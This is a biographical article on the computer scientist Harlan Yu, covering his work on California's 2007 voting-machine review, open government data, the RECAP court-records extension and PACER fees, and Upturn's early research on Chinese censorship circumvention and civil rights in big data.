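# Harlan Yu: From Princeton Computer Science to Leading Upturn

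## Princeton, voting machines and open government data

Harlan Yu is an American computer scientist who works on how technology affects civil rights. In 2011 he and David Robinson founded the consulting firm that became Upturn, a Washington nonprofit that studies the use of technology in areas such as policing, credit, hiring and housing. He led Upturn until 2026, when Tina M. Park succeeded him. His earlier research was on voting machine security and how governments publish data.

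### Training

Yu earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering and computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and a doctorate in computer science at Princeton. His biography at the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, where he was a non-residential fellow, also lists engineering and public policy roles at Google, a job as a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, and work at the US Department of Labor. He probably did some of this work during his graduate-school summers. In his dissertation, *Designing Software to Shape Open Government Policy* (2012), Yu thanks six people for their guidance during those summers, including David Wagner, a Berkeley computer scientist, and Andrew McLaughlin, who by 2009 was the deputy federal chief technology officer.

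At Princeton, Yu did his research at the Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) under its director, Edward Felten. CITP researchers work directly with policy makers, turn technical findings into practical proposals, and offer nonpartisan analysis to officials, companies, journalists and the public. Felten announced on Freedom to Tinker, the center's blog, that he would take leave from Princeton to become chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission in January 2011.

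Yu took his final oral examination on August 31, 2012, after he and Robinson had started their firm. The committee Lawson (2012) announced included Felten, Jennifer Rexford and Michael Freedman, as well as two members from outside computer science, Beth Noveck of New York Law School and the sociologist Matthew Salganik. The dissertation combines several joint projects, including the court-records tool RECAP and an essay on the meaning of "open government".

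### California's 2007 voting-machine review

After the disputed presidential election of 2000, Congress gave states money to replace punch cards with electronic equipment. Many counties bought touchscreen machines that record votes directly in computer memory. Felten's group had analyzed one of these machines before California asked its members for help. In *Security Analysis of the Diebold AccuVote-TS Voting Machine*, Feldman, Halderman and Felten found that an attacker with one minute's access to the machine or its memory card could install malicious code.

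In 2007 Debra Bowen, California's secretary of state and chief elections officer, commissioned the University of California to conduct a "top-to-bottom" review of the state's voting systems. Three vendors, Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia, submitted systems for full examination. Blaze (2007), in *California voting systems code review now released*, counted 42 researchers. Some studied the documentation, some checked whether voters with disabilities could use the machines, and "red teams" tried to break in. Yu reviewed source code. Wagner, in *Report on the California top-to-bottom review*, lists him on the Diebold team with J. Alex Halderman, Joseph Calandrino, Ariel Feldman, William Zeller and Wagner, who supervised all the code reviews. Everyone on that team except Wagner came from CITP.

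The reviewers had about two months. Blaze, who led the Sequoia code team, spent that time in a small windowless room with a monitored alarm and an isolated network, reading more than 800,000 lines of code with no voting machine on hand. Yu's team also worked from code and documents. In a passage reproduced in CTVotersCount's *Diebold Source Code*, the team says it never received several software components.

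Some of the faults were elementary. One Diebold password was "diebold". Another, as Felten pointed out in CITP's *More California E-Voting Reports Released; More Bad News*, was the sequence 1 to 8, although Diebold had claimed in 2003 that later versions of its software resolved the problem of fixed passwords. Yu's team also found several buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker take control of a program by sending it more data than it has room for. Diebold had ridiculed the idea that its code was vulnerable to them. The touchscreen stored votes in the order people cast them and recorded the time of each, so someone who obtained the records and had watched the queue could work out who voted for whom.

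The most serious finding was that an infection could spread, as Wagner's slides explain. One person with no special access could write malicious data onto one machine's memory card. On election night, officials upload the card's results at county headquarters, where flaws in the code that reads the card let the data infect the county's computers. Those computers then write the infection onto the cards for the next election, which carry it to every polling-place machine in the county.

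Yu's team blamed this on the system's overall design more than on particular bugs. A breach in one part exposed all the others, "like an ocean liner without watertight doors", and the team advised that re-engineering the system was the safest fix.

Bowen could not wait for that. Just before midnight on August 3, 2007, minutes ahead of a legal deadline, she withdrew approval from the three vendors' systems and then reapproved them with conditions. Government Technology's *California Decertifies Voting Machines, Conditions Applied for Use* and EFF give the main ones:

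- Counties could use Diebold and Sequoia touchscreens only for early voting and, on election day, at one machine per polling place for voters with disabilities.
- Officials had to count by hand every vote cast on those touchscreens, and the vendors had to pay for the additional audits.
- Officials had to reinstall the software from certified copies, change default passwords and encryption keys before each election, and close off unneeded ports.
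- The state banned all modem and wireless connections.
- Any machine that crashed had to leave service, and officials had to check all its votes by hand.

Hart's touchscreens were exempt from the one-machine limit and faced lighter audits. Bowen said she favored transparent systems that were easy to audit, and noted that at least two-thirds of the state's voters had used paper ballots the previous November. Her conditions did not change the software's design. The full hand count was probably the most important condition, because it gave officials a result that did not depend on trusting the software.

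The vendors complained that the tests had little in common with a real election. ABC News' *E-Voting OK With New Security* quotes Hart's objection that the researchers had "unfettered access" to code and documents, and Sequoia's that the procedures were "unrealistic". According to a press report that the blog Robalini (2007) copied, company officials said their own security measures and those of local election offices would counteract such worst cases. Sequoia added that nobody had ever successfully tampered with electronic voting in an actual election. Lake County News reported that Weir, a county election official, welcomed a hard test but thought Bowen should have stated outright that the machines contained no malicious code and that nobody had tampered with them in real voting.

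Blaze answered that the red teams had not succeeded by cheating, and that the code reviews showed the defenses they faced did not work. Yu's team agreed that good procedures could blunt some attacks, but found that the security of a Diebold election depended "almost entirely" on procedures. It doubted that officials would follow them perfectly every time, and thought some threats would be difficult or impossible to remedy that way.

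The vendors' objection had some merit, because reading code cannot establish how likely an attack is in a county with particular locks, seals and staff. But those local safeguards are much less reassuring when a virus can spread by memory card, because a lapse at one polling place can let it reach the rest of the county. Sequoia's clean record is also weak evidence of security, since a successful attack might well have gone unnoticed. *California source code study results* (Rubin, 2007) quotes the finding that Sequoia's mechanisms for transmitting results and updating software had no reliable means to detect tampering.

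### "Government Data and the Invisible Hand"

By the following spring Yu was working on information that the government already published, but in forms that were hard to use. He, Robinson, Zeller and Felten put a draft essay online in May 2008. In his CITP announcement, *Government Data and the Invisible Hand*, Felten said it offered advice to "the next Presidential administration". By the time the *Yale Journal of Law and Technology* published the final version, that administration was Barack Obama's. In *Government Data and the Invisible Hand*, Robinson, Yu and colleagues (2009) urged the administration to reduce the federal role in presenting information to citizens, a proposal they admitted was counter-intuitive.

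Yu later reworked the essay as a chapter of his dissertation, with examples that explain its impatience with federal websites. Visitors to the Federal Communications Commission's website could not search the text of filings, even when the files were searchable. Designers of federal websites had to comply with twenty-two sets of rules. When the government built Regulations.gov as a single site for proposed regulations, it forbade agencies to run duplicate systems, and the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Transportation had to close their own better ones. Joshua Tauberer, a graduate student in linguistics, built GovTrack.us in his spare time by reprocessing tens of thousands of congressional web pages into a usable record of bills and votes.

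Programmers usually keep a website's data in one program and the pages that display it in another. The essay proposes dividing the work between institutions the same way, with agencies responsible for the data and private groups, commercial or nonprofit, responsible for most of the sites where people read and search it.

Agencies would therefore have to publish what people now call open data, meaning information released in bulk, in formats that software can read and anyone can reuse. The data would be free of charge and in a structured format such as XML, which labels the parts of a document so that a program can pick out the date or the issuing agency, for example. Each item would have a permanent web address, and feeds would list new items. The paper tied these demands to eight principles from the Open Government Working Group, under which government data should be complete, primary, timely,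 accessible, machine-processable, non-discriminatory, non-proprietary and license-free.

The "invisible hand" of the title is competition among private developers. Nobody knows in advance which search tool, map or discussion forum will prove most useful, so the authors would let many people build them and see which succeed. They expected private developers to make mistakes too, but to recover from them faster than an agency could. A private site can also delete spam and abuse from a forum about government documents as it likes, whereas the First Amendment may stop the government from moderating such a forum itself.

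To keep agencies to this arrangement, the authors proposed requiring federal websites to draw their data from the same public infrastructure that outsiders use. An agency that neglected its data feed would then damage its own site, and outside developers would always have data as good as the agency's own designers had. If no good private site emerged for some body of data, the agency could keep running its own at public expense, though the authors expected such cases to be a minority.

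In the Google Groups thread *Paper: "Government Data and the Invisible Hand"*, one reader objected that this misunderstood the purpose of government websites. The reader argued that these sites also provide services, often as a public good or a justified monopoly, and that the rules on them reflect that role. The essay's fallback partly answers the objection, since it lets an agency keep a site that nobody else will build. It helps less where a private site exists but serves only the users its owner finds worth serving.

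A more obvious worry is that a private site might alter the data. Yu and his co-authors relied first on reputation. They expected newspapers, parties and activist groups to run or endorse sites, readers to choose ones they trusted, and the press to punish any site that cheated. Anyone still in doubt could follow the permanent address back to the government's original. They proposed digital signatures for cases where someone has to prove that a document is genuine. The agency uses a secret key to compute a signature for each item and publishes the two together, and a private site passes on both. The reader's software can then check, without visiting the government's site, that only the holder of the key could have produced the signature and that nobody has changed the item since.

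Signing solves the stated problem if the agency keeps its key safe and people check the signatures. Yu adds in a footnote that a signature proves where data came from, not that they are correct, so an agency can sign an error. Signing items one by one also does little against omission. A site could hide every inconvenient document, or bury it on the tenth page of results, and still show a valid signature on everything it displayed. To find what was missing, readers would still depend on rival sites and the public feed.

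### What governments adopted

The Obama administration quickly adopted policies like those the essay proposed. In 2009 it opened Data.gov, a catalog of raw agency data, and then ordered executive agencies to contribute to it. By 2012 the catalog held thousands of datasets. San Francisco and Chicago built similar catalogs. Yu wrote in his dissertation that governments around the world had implemented the essay's core idea "extensively". It is hard to tell how much of this the essay caused, since other people were also pressing for open data then.

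The Federal Register is the daily publication in which agencies announce rules, proposed rules and notices. In October 2009 the government released it in XML for the first time, with back issues to 2000. In its announcement, the White House (2009) pointed readers to FedThread, a site CITP launched the same day. Yu, Calandrino, Feldman and Zeller developed it, and Felten and Stephen Schultze led the project. Users could attach a note to any paragraph of the Register, search it by text, date or agency, and turn a search into an email alert or a web feed, according to Madisonian's *Open Government Update GPO and CITP's FedThread Project* (2009). The notes had no official standing, so anyone who wanted an agency to consider a comment on a proposed rule still had to file it through the formal procedure.

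That December, McLaughlin cited FedThread as the sort of application the White House wanted to see, according to Free Government Information's *White House praises Princeton Federal Register application*. He was one of Yu's summer mentors, so his praise was not entirely independent. Better evidence comes from Michael White of the Office of the Federal Register, who wrote in a post Yu quotes that FedThread "helped convince us" that the office could build a modern site from the XML. The office built the site in 2010 with the founders of GovPulse.us, another private project, and later consulted CITP. The Princeton group announced FedThread's retirement in CITP's *Retiring FedThread* (2011).

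Private developers had experimented with open data and found useful features, much as the essay predicted. But the government then added those features to its own website, while the essay had expected agencies to leave more of the presentation to others.

The rule about a shared feed fared worse. Yu concedes in his dissertation that it had so far "turned out to be too strong". Governments set up separate data catalogs and left their existing websites alone. He explains that a separate catalog spares an agency from rebuilding old web systems and lets officials start with harmless data and put off whatever is politically sensitive. He warned that without a stricter rule, many datasets of strong public interest might never appear. The concession matters because the rule was the essay's main way to prevent neglect. If an agency's website does not depend on its public data, the agency can let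 those data go stale without noticing.

### The US Code as software

In another chapter of the dissertation, Yu asks why software cannot easily show citizens how a bill would change the law. He treats the US Code, the compilation of federal law by subject, as a large program full of bugs. Congress had enacted only 26 of the Code's 51 titles as law in their own right. For the other 25, the original statutes remained authoritative, and drafters had to amend those instead. This leads to mistakes. Yu counted more than 3,000 instructions that editors could not carry out as written and at least 90 pairs of provisions that share a citation. He proposes that Congress enact every title, arrange the whole Code as a strict tree, and write each bill as a list of insert, delete and replace commands that a computer can test before the vote. He thought this might be a long way off because Congress would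 have to change its habits so much. He also cites a drafting error in the provision that lets federal courts charge for PACER, their online records system. Its drafter failed to amend the right title, so the provision appears in the Code only as a note beneath another section.

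## RECAP and the fight over paid court records

The federal courts started PACER, short for Public Access to Court Electronic Records, in 1988 as a dial-up service that offered case lists and summaries for 60 cents a minute. They launched a web version in 1998 and later added the filings themselves, such as complaints, motions, briefs and orders. By 2012, according to Yu, the courts counted 500 million documents from 41 million cases.

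Yu tried to make those documents free with RECAP, a browser extension whose name is PACER spelled backwards. He built it with two CITP colleagues, Stephen Schultze and Timothy B. Lee, and Felten advised them. In CITP's *Free Law Project Partnering in Stewardship of RECAP*, Schultze recalls that after he gave a talk at the center about PACER's prices, Yu and Lee came to him with the idea of an extension that would let people share the records they had bought.

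### What PACER charged

In April 2012 the price rose from eight cents to ten cents a page, so a 20-page brief cost $2.00. PACER also charged ten cents for every 4,320 bytes of search results, and the docket, the numbered list of filings in a case, could add a dollar or two in a long case. The courts waived the bill of anyone who ran up $15 or less in a quarter. They expected 75 to 80 percent of users to pay nothing, according to the notice quoted in infoDOCKET's *Legal Research* (2011).

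The fees therefore fell mostly on people who needed many records. Yale's law library told students and faculty to get its approval first if they wanted it to cover their PACER charges. The Department of Justice paid $4 million in 2009 to read public records. Academics who wanted to study thousands of cases at once could rarely afford to. Yu thought PACER also put off occasional users, because registering required a credit card number.

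The E-Government Act of 2002 lets the courts charge for access "only to the extent necessary". Schultze went through the courts' budget documents, which put PACER's expenses at roughly $25 million a year. Users paid about $90 million in 2010. The courts spent the difference on other technology, including flat-screen monitors and audiovisual equipment for courtrooms.

Yu considered even $25 million wasteful, because more than 200 courts each ran their own copy of the software on their own machines. He estimated that Amazon could host the whole database for less than $2 million a year. That figure covered only storage and bandwidth, so a working system would have cost more.

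The courts did not accept that they were overcharging. The Judicial Conference's *Electronic Public Access Fee Schedule* (2012) describes the fees as necessary to reimburse the expenses of electronic public access. The dispute depended largely on which expenses counted, because the courts also used PACER fees to pay for the separate electronic filing system through which lawyers submit the documents available on PACER.

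### Malamud and Swartz

Yu saw no legal barrier to sharing a court record once somebody had paid for it. Lawyers hold copyright in their briefs, and no court had ruled on reposting briefs, but legal scholars thought this would probably count as fair use.

In early 2008 Carl Malamud, who runs the nonprofit Public.Resource.Org, asked PACER users to "recycle" documents they had bought by uploading them to his website. Few did, because they had to upload each file by hand. The files also arrived without a case name or docket number, so Malamud had to open every one to catalog it.

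Later that year, while the courts were testing free PACER terminals in sixteen libraries, Malamud suggested that volunteers use them to copy documents onto USB drives. Aaron Swartz, a young activist, automated the copying and downloaded more than 19 million pages, with case information. The courts and the Government Printing Office then ended the whole library trial, claiming that someone had compromised PACER's security. Swartz's method worked very well, but it depended on free access that the courts could withdraw.

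RECAP relied on people who were already paying for court records, and uploaded the documents for them. Schultze later wrote that Swartz had helped inspire the project. Malamud supplied its first stock of documents, more than a million by the launch in August 2009. The team's post *A Million Documents At Your Fingertips* (2009), which Free Law Project now hosts, lists 238,098 from the federal trial court in Manhattan.

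### How a purchase becomes a free copy

In the version Yu described in 2012, a document passed through five steps:

1. A user with the extension installed logs in to PACER and buys a docket or a filing as usual.
2. The extension recognizes the purchase from the page's web address and uploads a copy to the team's server in the background. It sends the court, case and document numbers too, so nobody has to catalog the file by hand.
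3. The server indexes the record. If it is a filing, the server also searches the text for anything that looks like a Social Security number, and holds back any match for a person to review.
4. The server sends the record to the Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library, which stores it at no charge with the rest of that case.
5. When the next user opens the docket on PACER, the extension checks the index and puts a small "R" icon beside the paid link to each document in the archive. The user clicks the icon and downloads the free copy.

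Dockets took more work, because PACER lets users buy them in pieces. Suppose one user buys only entries 1 to 10. The server converts that page into XML and stores it as the master copy for the case. When a second user buys entries 11 to 25, the server converts the new page and adds its entries to the master copy. The archive now has entries 1 to 25, although neither user bought all of them. A lock on the case prevents simultaneous uploads from overwriting each other.

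Merging completes only the list. Each filing on it still costs money until somebody buys that filing and RECAP uploads it.

### Yu's design lessons

Yu drew six lessons from RECAP for other civic software. The first was to divide the work. Buying everything on PACER would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but RECAP collected documents that people were already buying. The second was to set a common format so that the pieces would fit together. The team's XML dockets also let trusted partners such as Justia, a legal information site, add records in bulk.

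He also thought that users needed to benefit themselves. Besides saving lawyers money, RECAP fixed some of PACER's faults. PACER gave downloaded filings meaningless names, so the extension offered names containing the court and case number. Some versions of PACER also stopped browsers from keeping a copy of a docket, so a user who pressed the back button paid for it again. RECAP let the browser keep the copy. Sharing also had to be effortless, because lawyers who bill by the hour could hardly spend a client's time on uploads.

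The fifth lesson was to earn trust. Some lawyers feared that the extension would expose documents before they became public, or reveal which cases they were researching. The team added an icon that was blue when RECAP was active and gray when it was not, and showed a pop-up message for every upload. The server discarded the login names and client codes that PACER prints on its receipts. Lawyers could switch RECAP off for a sensitive case, but they then lost the free links, which gave them a reason to switch it back on.

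Yu's last lesson was to plan for the public's concerns, above all about privacy.

### The archive in 2012

By 2012, thousands of PACER users had installed the extension. The archive held more than 2.7 million documents from over 640,000 cases. Buying those documents would have cost more than $1.5 million, but they made up only about 0.5 percent of PACER.

Yu argued that the percentage understated the archive's usefulness because most readers look at a few prominent cases and almost nobody reads the many routine ones, so an archive built from purchases fills up first with the documents people want. This is plausible, but a better measure would be how often users found a free copy of what they were looking for, and Yu does not give that figure. His argument also fits only part of the collection, because some of Malamud's collection came from bulk downloading. Malamud had supplied more than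 a million documents by the launch, with about a million more expected within weeks.

Four Princeton students built a search site for the archive, and Yu thought the site was much easier to use than PACER. Political scientists used the archive's records to sort civil complaints into types.

### The courts' objections

When RECAP came out, the courts emailed PACER users to warn that it might be dangerous because it was open-source software. The federal court in Brooklyn put a notice on its login page saying that anyone could modify the program for "benign or malicious purposes", and the notice was still there in June 2012. That is true of all open-source software, and the passage Yu quotes does not identify a flaw in RECAP. The team saw publishing the code as a safeguard, since anyone could inspect what the extension did.

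Lawyers worried that using RECAP could lose them access to PACER, whose terms forbade collecting data "in a manner which avoids billing". Without PACER, they could hardly practice in federal court. The team designed RECAP so that the courts could not easily tell who was using it. This proved unnecessary within weeks, when the courts' Administrative Office said it had "no problem with counsel using RECAP".

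Privacy was a harder problem. Paper court files were public, but few people would travel to a courthouse to read about a stranger's bankruptcy. The courts did not adopt formal rules requiring lawyers to remove certain sensitive details until 2007, and the rules did not cover older filings. Malamud checked 2.7 million PACER documents and found more than 1,500 with Social Security numbers or other sensitive information. Lee estimated that tens of thousands of files had black boxes drawn over text that remained underneath.

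RECAP received a few privacy complaints a week, typically from people who had searched for their own names. The team removed documents that it believed broke the courts' privacy rules. It let search engines index dockets but not filings, and it did not make scanned pages searchable. The automatic check for Social Security numbers worked only on files that already contained searchable text.

Yu also argued that the fees gave people little lasting protection, since data brokers were already mining PACER. He wanted the courts to decide openly what to redact or seal. Dave Lewis, a reader who commented on the CITP post, thought that keeping records in courthouses or behind a low paywall struck the right balance, because free online access would let anyone look up an acquaintance's criminal charge for amusement. Lewis has a point, since even a small fee may discourage casual searches. But a fee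 restricts access to harmless filings as much as damaging ones, and it doesn't stop anyone willing to pay.

The courts also had a financial reason to keep the fees, which paid for much of their technology. The team answered that providing public access cost far less than users were paying. But Yu accepted that the courts were unlikely to give up the money unless Congress replaced it, which the responsible House subcommittee had not seriously considered. RECAP does not seem to have reduced this income much. In a coalition letter, Fix the Court (2026), which campaigns for openness in the federal courts, puts PACER revenue at $154.1 million in fiscal 2025, well above the 2010 figure.

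### Free Law Project takes over

By 2014, RECAP's three developers had all taken on other work. That May, Free Law Project took over running RECAP from CITP. The nonprofit's website, CourtListener, already offered free court opinions. Carver explains in *Our RECAP partnership with Princeton University's CITP* that the two collections overlapped little because CourtListener had concentrated on appeals courts and largely left the federal trial courts to RECAP. Yu, Lee and Schultze agreed to keep helping maintain RECAP.

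The archive has since grown to tens of millions of documents, according to Free Law Project's *RECAP Suite*. It covers every unsealed federal case and contains hundreds of millions of docket entries, according to the group's *Federal cases and filings*. About 30,000 people use the extension.

Besides the records it gets through the extension, Free Law Project now also collects docket entries from the courts' public feeds, downloads the opinions they release free each night, and buys records for clients. As a result, the archive can list nearly every case but still lack many of the filings. UNC Law Library's *PACER Alternatives and Cost Cutting Strategies in Anticipation of Fee Increases* (2026) recommends the archive as a free alternative but warns of this limit. Free Law Project has also made scanned pages searchable, which Yu's team had avoided doing to protect privacy.

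### The $125 million settlement

In April 2016, three nonprofits, the National Veterans Legal Services Program, the National Consumer Law Center and the Alliance for Justice, sued the government over PACER fees. They argued that the courts were violating the E-Government Act by charging far more than it cost to provide access.

In 2018 Judge Huvelle of the federal district court in Washington ruled partly in their favor. CITP's *Judge Declares Some PACER Fees Illegal but Does Not Go Far Enough*, by Schultze, gives the courts' 2016 figures for the disputed spending. Huvelle barred the courts from spending PACER fees on courtroom technology, which had taken about $25 million in 2016. She allowed them to spend the fees on the electronic filing system, which had taken about $40 million, because PACER "cannot be divorced from" it.

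Schultze thought she had this backwards. PACER would have little content without the filing system, but the courts would need the filing system even if the public never read a page. He thought readers should pay only the extra cost of giving them access. In 2020 the appeals court agreed with Huvelle's reading of the law and held that fees may cover only the expenses of services that provide public access to electronic docket information.

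The parties then negotiated for nearly two years and settled for $125 million. Freeman's March 20 opinion in *National Veterans Legal Services Program v. United States* (2026) rejected an objector's appeal and upheld the settlement. At least $100 million goes to people and organizations that paid PACER fees between April 21, 2010 and May 31, 2018. Each gets back everything they paid up to $350, and any money left is divided in proportion to what each paid above $350. In June, Mealey's *Federal Circuit Denies Rehearing After Upholding PACER Class Settlement* (2026) reported that the appeals court had refused to rehear the case.

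PACER brings in more than that sum in a single year. The courts stopped spending the fees on the prohibited items in 2018 but kept the price at ten cents a page. Schultze wrote that he had suggested a lawsuit before the nonprofits' lawyers brought one, but he does not say that his suggestion prompted their suit or that RECAP played any part in it.

### The 2027 increase and the Open Courts Act

As of December 2026, PACER still charges ten cents a page. It caps the price of most documents at $3.00, but not the price of search results or transcripts, and it waives bills of up to $30 a quarter. On January 1, 2027, the price will rise to 12 cents a page for five years, and the waiver limit will rise to $40. The courts confirmed the change on December 3 in the bulletin *PACER Fee Increase Effective January 1, 2027* (2026). The 20-page brief will cost $2.40 at the new price.

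Light users will be able to view 333 pages a quarter without paying, up from 300, but someone who views 1,000 pages will pay $120 instead of $100. According to PACER's *Temporary Fee Increase Effective Jan. 1, 2027* (2026), the money will help pay for a new case management and public access system. In *PACER Fees Are Going Up 20%. They Should Be Going Away*, for Free Law Project, Reitman (2026) doubts that the increase will be temporary. The per-page price has risen from seven cents to eight to ten, and has never come down.

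On June 2, 2026, Senators John Kennedy and Ron Wyden introduced the *Open Courts Act of 2026*, a bill to abolish the fees. It would require the courts to replace PACER and the filing system with one central system. The public could search it for free and download records in bulk, and every document would have a permanent web address, much as Yu and his co-authors had wanted for government data generally.

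The courts would have five years to build the system, or six if they told Congress they needed more time, and the ban on access fees would take effect only at that deadline. In the meantime, they would charge extra to bulk users and to anyone outside government whose fees reached $25,000 in a quarter. After that, federal agencies would pay a yearly sum equal to their old PACER bills. If that was not enough, the courts would set additional fees for filing cases, with an exemption for most people who earn less than $250,000 a year.

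Wyden expects the new system to save more than $60 million a year in operating costs, according to the Office of Senator Kennedy. Fix the Court expects the courts to resist, as they did when Congress considered an earlier version of the bill. In 2022 the Administrative Office estimated that the work would cost $180 million, a figure the coalition disputes. The office announced in March 2026 that it was developing its own replacement for PACER, but the coalition objects that the courts would not have to make it free.

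Free Law Project and Public.Resource.Org signed the coalition's letter, and EFF also supports the bill. RECAP's current managers are therefore campaigning for the change that Yu's team wanted, though this does not show that RECAP led to the bill. The earlier version passed the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously in 2021 and again in 2022, but Congress ran out of time to pass it. The new bill will also lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

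## From Robinson + Yu to Upturn

Yu's co-founder, David Robinson, had helped run CITP in its early years. InfluenceWatch's *Upturn inc*, a profile by a conservative watchdog group, calls him the center's first director in 2007, while The Org's *David Robinson* lists him as associate director. Associate director seems more likely, since Felten was the director. Robinson was also the first-named author of "Government Data and the Invisible Hand", the essay on federal websites.

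Robinson and Yu started Robinson + Yu while Yu was still a doctoral student. According to Upturn's history page, it advised nonprofits and foundations on civil rights, surveillance, anti-censorship, consumer privacy, voting and government transparency. Yu had already studied voting and transparency at Princeton, but censorship and civil rights were further from his earlier research. Civil rights later became the organization's main subject.

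### Two meanings of "open government"

In *The New Ambiguity of "Open Government"* (2012), an essay for the *UCLA Law Review*'s online journal, Yu and Robinson argued that "open government," a useful political term, had lost its meaning. One of its earliest known uses is in a 1953 report for the American Society of Newspaper Editors, which was pressing for access to official records. Congress passed the Freedom of Information Act in 1966, and for decades afterwards legislators and judges used the phrase for disclosures that let the public hold officials to account.

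Under Obama the phrase also came to cover open data on any subject. Yu and Robinson gave the example of two Hungarian cities, Budapest and Szeged, which published transit timetables in a format software could read, so that Google Maps could plan trips there. The timetables were open government data, but they did nothing to make Hungary's leaders more accountable. Conversely, a government could release on paper all the information citizens needed to hold it accountable.

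The authors proposed judging each disclosure on two separate scales. One runs from "inert" to "adaptable" and describes how easily other people can put the data to new uses. That depends mostly on the format, but also on whether anyone has the skills and equipment to work with it. The other scale describes the benefit that people expect from the disclosure, and runs from better public services to public accountability. These are some of the essay's examples, with the service end of the second scale on the left and the accountability end on the right:

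| | Buses | Government contracts | Campaign finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Most adaptable** | Live feed of bus locations | Open feed of contract data | Machine-readable data in bulk |
| | Machine-readable timetable | Tables on a website | Searchable website |
| | PDF of the printed timetable | PDFs of requests for proposals | Paper report of combined figures |
| **Most inert** | Printed timetable | Printed requests for proposals | Disorganized filing cabinet |

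A machine-readable bus timetable is therefore highly adaptable but does little for accountability. Campaign finance records in a filing cabinet matter a great deal politically, but hardly anyone can use them.

The second scale is less clear-cut than the first. A live feed of bus locations helps passengers, but a local newspaper could also use it to check how often buses run late. Yu and Robinson accepted that many disclosures serve both purposes and called their scheme a simplification. They also saw some advantage in the ambiguity, since a government might put its contracts online to help businesses and unintentionally make corruption easier to spot.

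But they worried more that governments would claim credit for accountability by publishing harmless data. More than 55 countries, including Russia, had made "open government" pledges through an international partnership whose goals included accountability and better services. Nathaniel Heller, who helped create that partnership, doubted that a new data website was the best use of the Kenyan government's money and political effort. Beth Noveck, who had run Obama's open government program and was on Yu's dissertation committee, wrote in 2011 that the term "open government" had been "a bad choice" because it caused so much confusion.

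Noveck's admission is good evidence that the label confused people, even inside the White House. The evidence that open data displaces harder reforms is weaker, because Kenya might not have opened up its party finances even without the website.

### The China survey

The firm's work on censorship included a study of how people in China got around the Great Firewall, the system the government uses to block or slow access to foreign websites. For *Collateral Freedom* (2013), Robinson, Yu and Anne An surveyed 1,175 people who had used software to get past the firewall. Radio Free Asia's Open Technology Fund paid for the study, which was meant mainly for people who develop or fund such software.

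They found that respondents mostly relied on tools that the censors could not block without disrupting business. The most popular was GoAgent, which 37 percent had used in the past month. Paid and free virtual private networks (VPNs) followed, at 30 and 24 percent. VPNs are encrypted connections like those that multinational companies use to link their Chinese offices to headquarters. Tools built specifically to defeat censorship had fewer recent users. Only 15 percent had used Freegate in the past month, although another 44 percent had used it earlier. For Tor, which gives stronger privacy, the figures were 5 and 27 percent.

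GoAgent had this protection because it ran on Google's cloud hosting service, where each user uploaded a copy of the program to fetch blocked pages and pass them on. The traffic went to the same numerical addresses as Gmail and Google's business software, so blocking those addresses would have cut off companies too. The censors instead tampered with the directory that translates website names into addresses, so that the names Google used for its hosting service led nowhere. GoAgent got past this by contacting the addresses directly.

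The authors called the result "collateral freedom" and advised funders to support tools that share their infrastructure with businesses. They thought that journalists and dissidents still needed specialized tools with strong privacy, but that most people willing to install software cared more about speed and reliability. In the survey, 89 percent said they wanted to reach Google or another search engine, and only 7 percent wanted to communicate privately with people in China.

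A survey of users can't show why the censors left a tool alone. The case of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, provides better evidence. China blocked it in January 2013, probably because of something a user had posted. The site encrypted its connections, so the censors could not block one page without blocking the whole site. Chinese programmers protested, and the authorities restored access.

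The protection had limits. The authorities had blocked Google's core infrastructure for a day during a Communist Party congress in late 2012, and they were introducing rules requiring VPN providers to collect customers' real names. The paper predicted that these rules would help censors tell ordinary users from companies. It also conceded that censors might be more likely to block a business platform if more people used it to avoid censorship.

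Nobody had a list of these users to sample from at random, so the team used a "snowball" method. It sent the survey to 51 contacts and asked them to pass it on. Seventeen did, and two of them, entrepreneurs in Hangzhou and Shanghai, brought in 906 of the 1,175 respondents. About 87 percent of the sample were men, the median age was 26, and almost 80 percent had a university degree. Robinson and colleagues said they could not claim that their sample represented all Chinese users.

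The two entrepreneurs' networks affected the results. Among the 269 people recruited by everyone else, GoAgent fell to 25 percent, behind paid VPNs at 29 percent, and Freegate rose to 22 percent, slightly ahead of free VPNs. Tools with business uses still led in that group, but by much less. A 2010 survey of about 5,400 people by the blogger Jason Ng found that 71 percent used specialized tools. The authors thought better blocking since then might explain the difference.

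Their sample also missed many less technical users. Harvard researchers had found that simple web proxies, sites that fetch a blocked page without any special software, were much more popular than VPNs or specialized tools, but only 15 of the 1,175 respondents had used only web proxies. The survey is therefore a useful guide to what young, technically skilled users were doing in late 2012, but a poor guide to how common each tool was in China.

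The team did not publish its raw data because someone might have combined it with other information to identify respondents. Instead, the team offered the data to other researchers under safeguards. Yu had spent years arguing that governments should release data in bulk, but disclosure posed a much greater risk to people who had answered questions about evading censorship.

### The Civil Rights Principles

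In February 2014 a coalition of civil rights and media justice groups released the Civil Rights Principles for the Era of Big Data. Robinson + Yu served as its technical adviser. "Big data" was then a common name for the large-scale collection and analysis of information about people. Wade Henderson, president of The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, one of the groups that endorsed the principles, wrote that national civil rights organizations had never before spoken publicly about what privacy and big data meant for disadvantaged groups. He summarized the principles as five demands:

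- End high-tech profiling.
- Look harder at automated decisions that affect employment, health, education and credit.
- Uphold constitutional principles of privacy and free association.
- Give people more control over their personal information.
- Protect people, especially disadvantaged people, from the harm that inaccurate data cause.

Policy makers, companies and advocates then wanted to know what these problems looked like in practice. In September 2014, Robinson, Yu and their colleague Aaron Rieke responded with *Civil Rights, Big Data, and Our Algorithmic Future*, a collection of examples. Henderson wrote the foreword, and the Ford Foundation funded the collection.

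One example is E-Verify, the federal system that more than 500,000 employers used to check whether new workers could legally work in the United States. The employer enters details from a form the worker filled out, and E-Verify compares them with government records. If the details do not match, the employer receives a notice that the worker may not be eligible.

Many mismatches have innocent causes. Government databases shorten long names in different ways, and someone who marries may still be on file under an earlier name. Whether such differences trigger a mismatch depends on how strict the matching rules are, but the government did not disclose the rules E-Verify used. A worker who received a wrong notice had to contest it, which could take weeks. In the meantime, some employers unlawfully cut the worker's pay, delayed training or restricted work.

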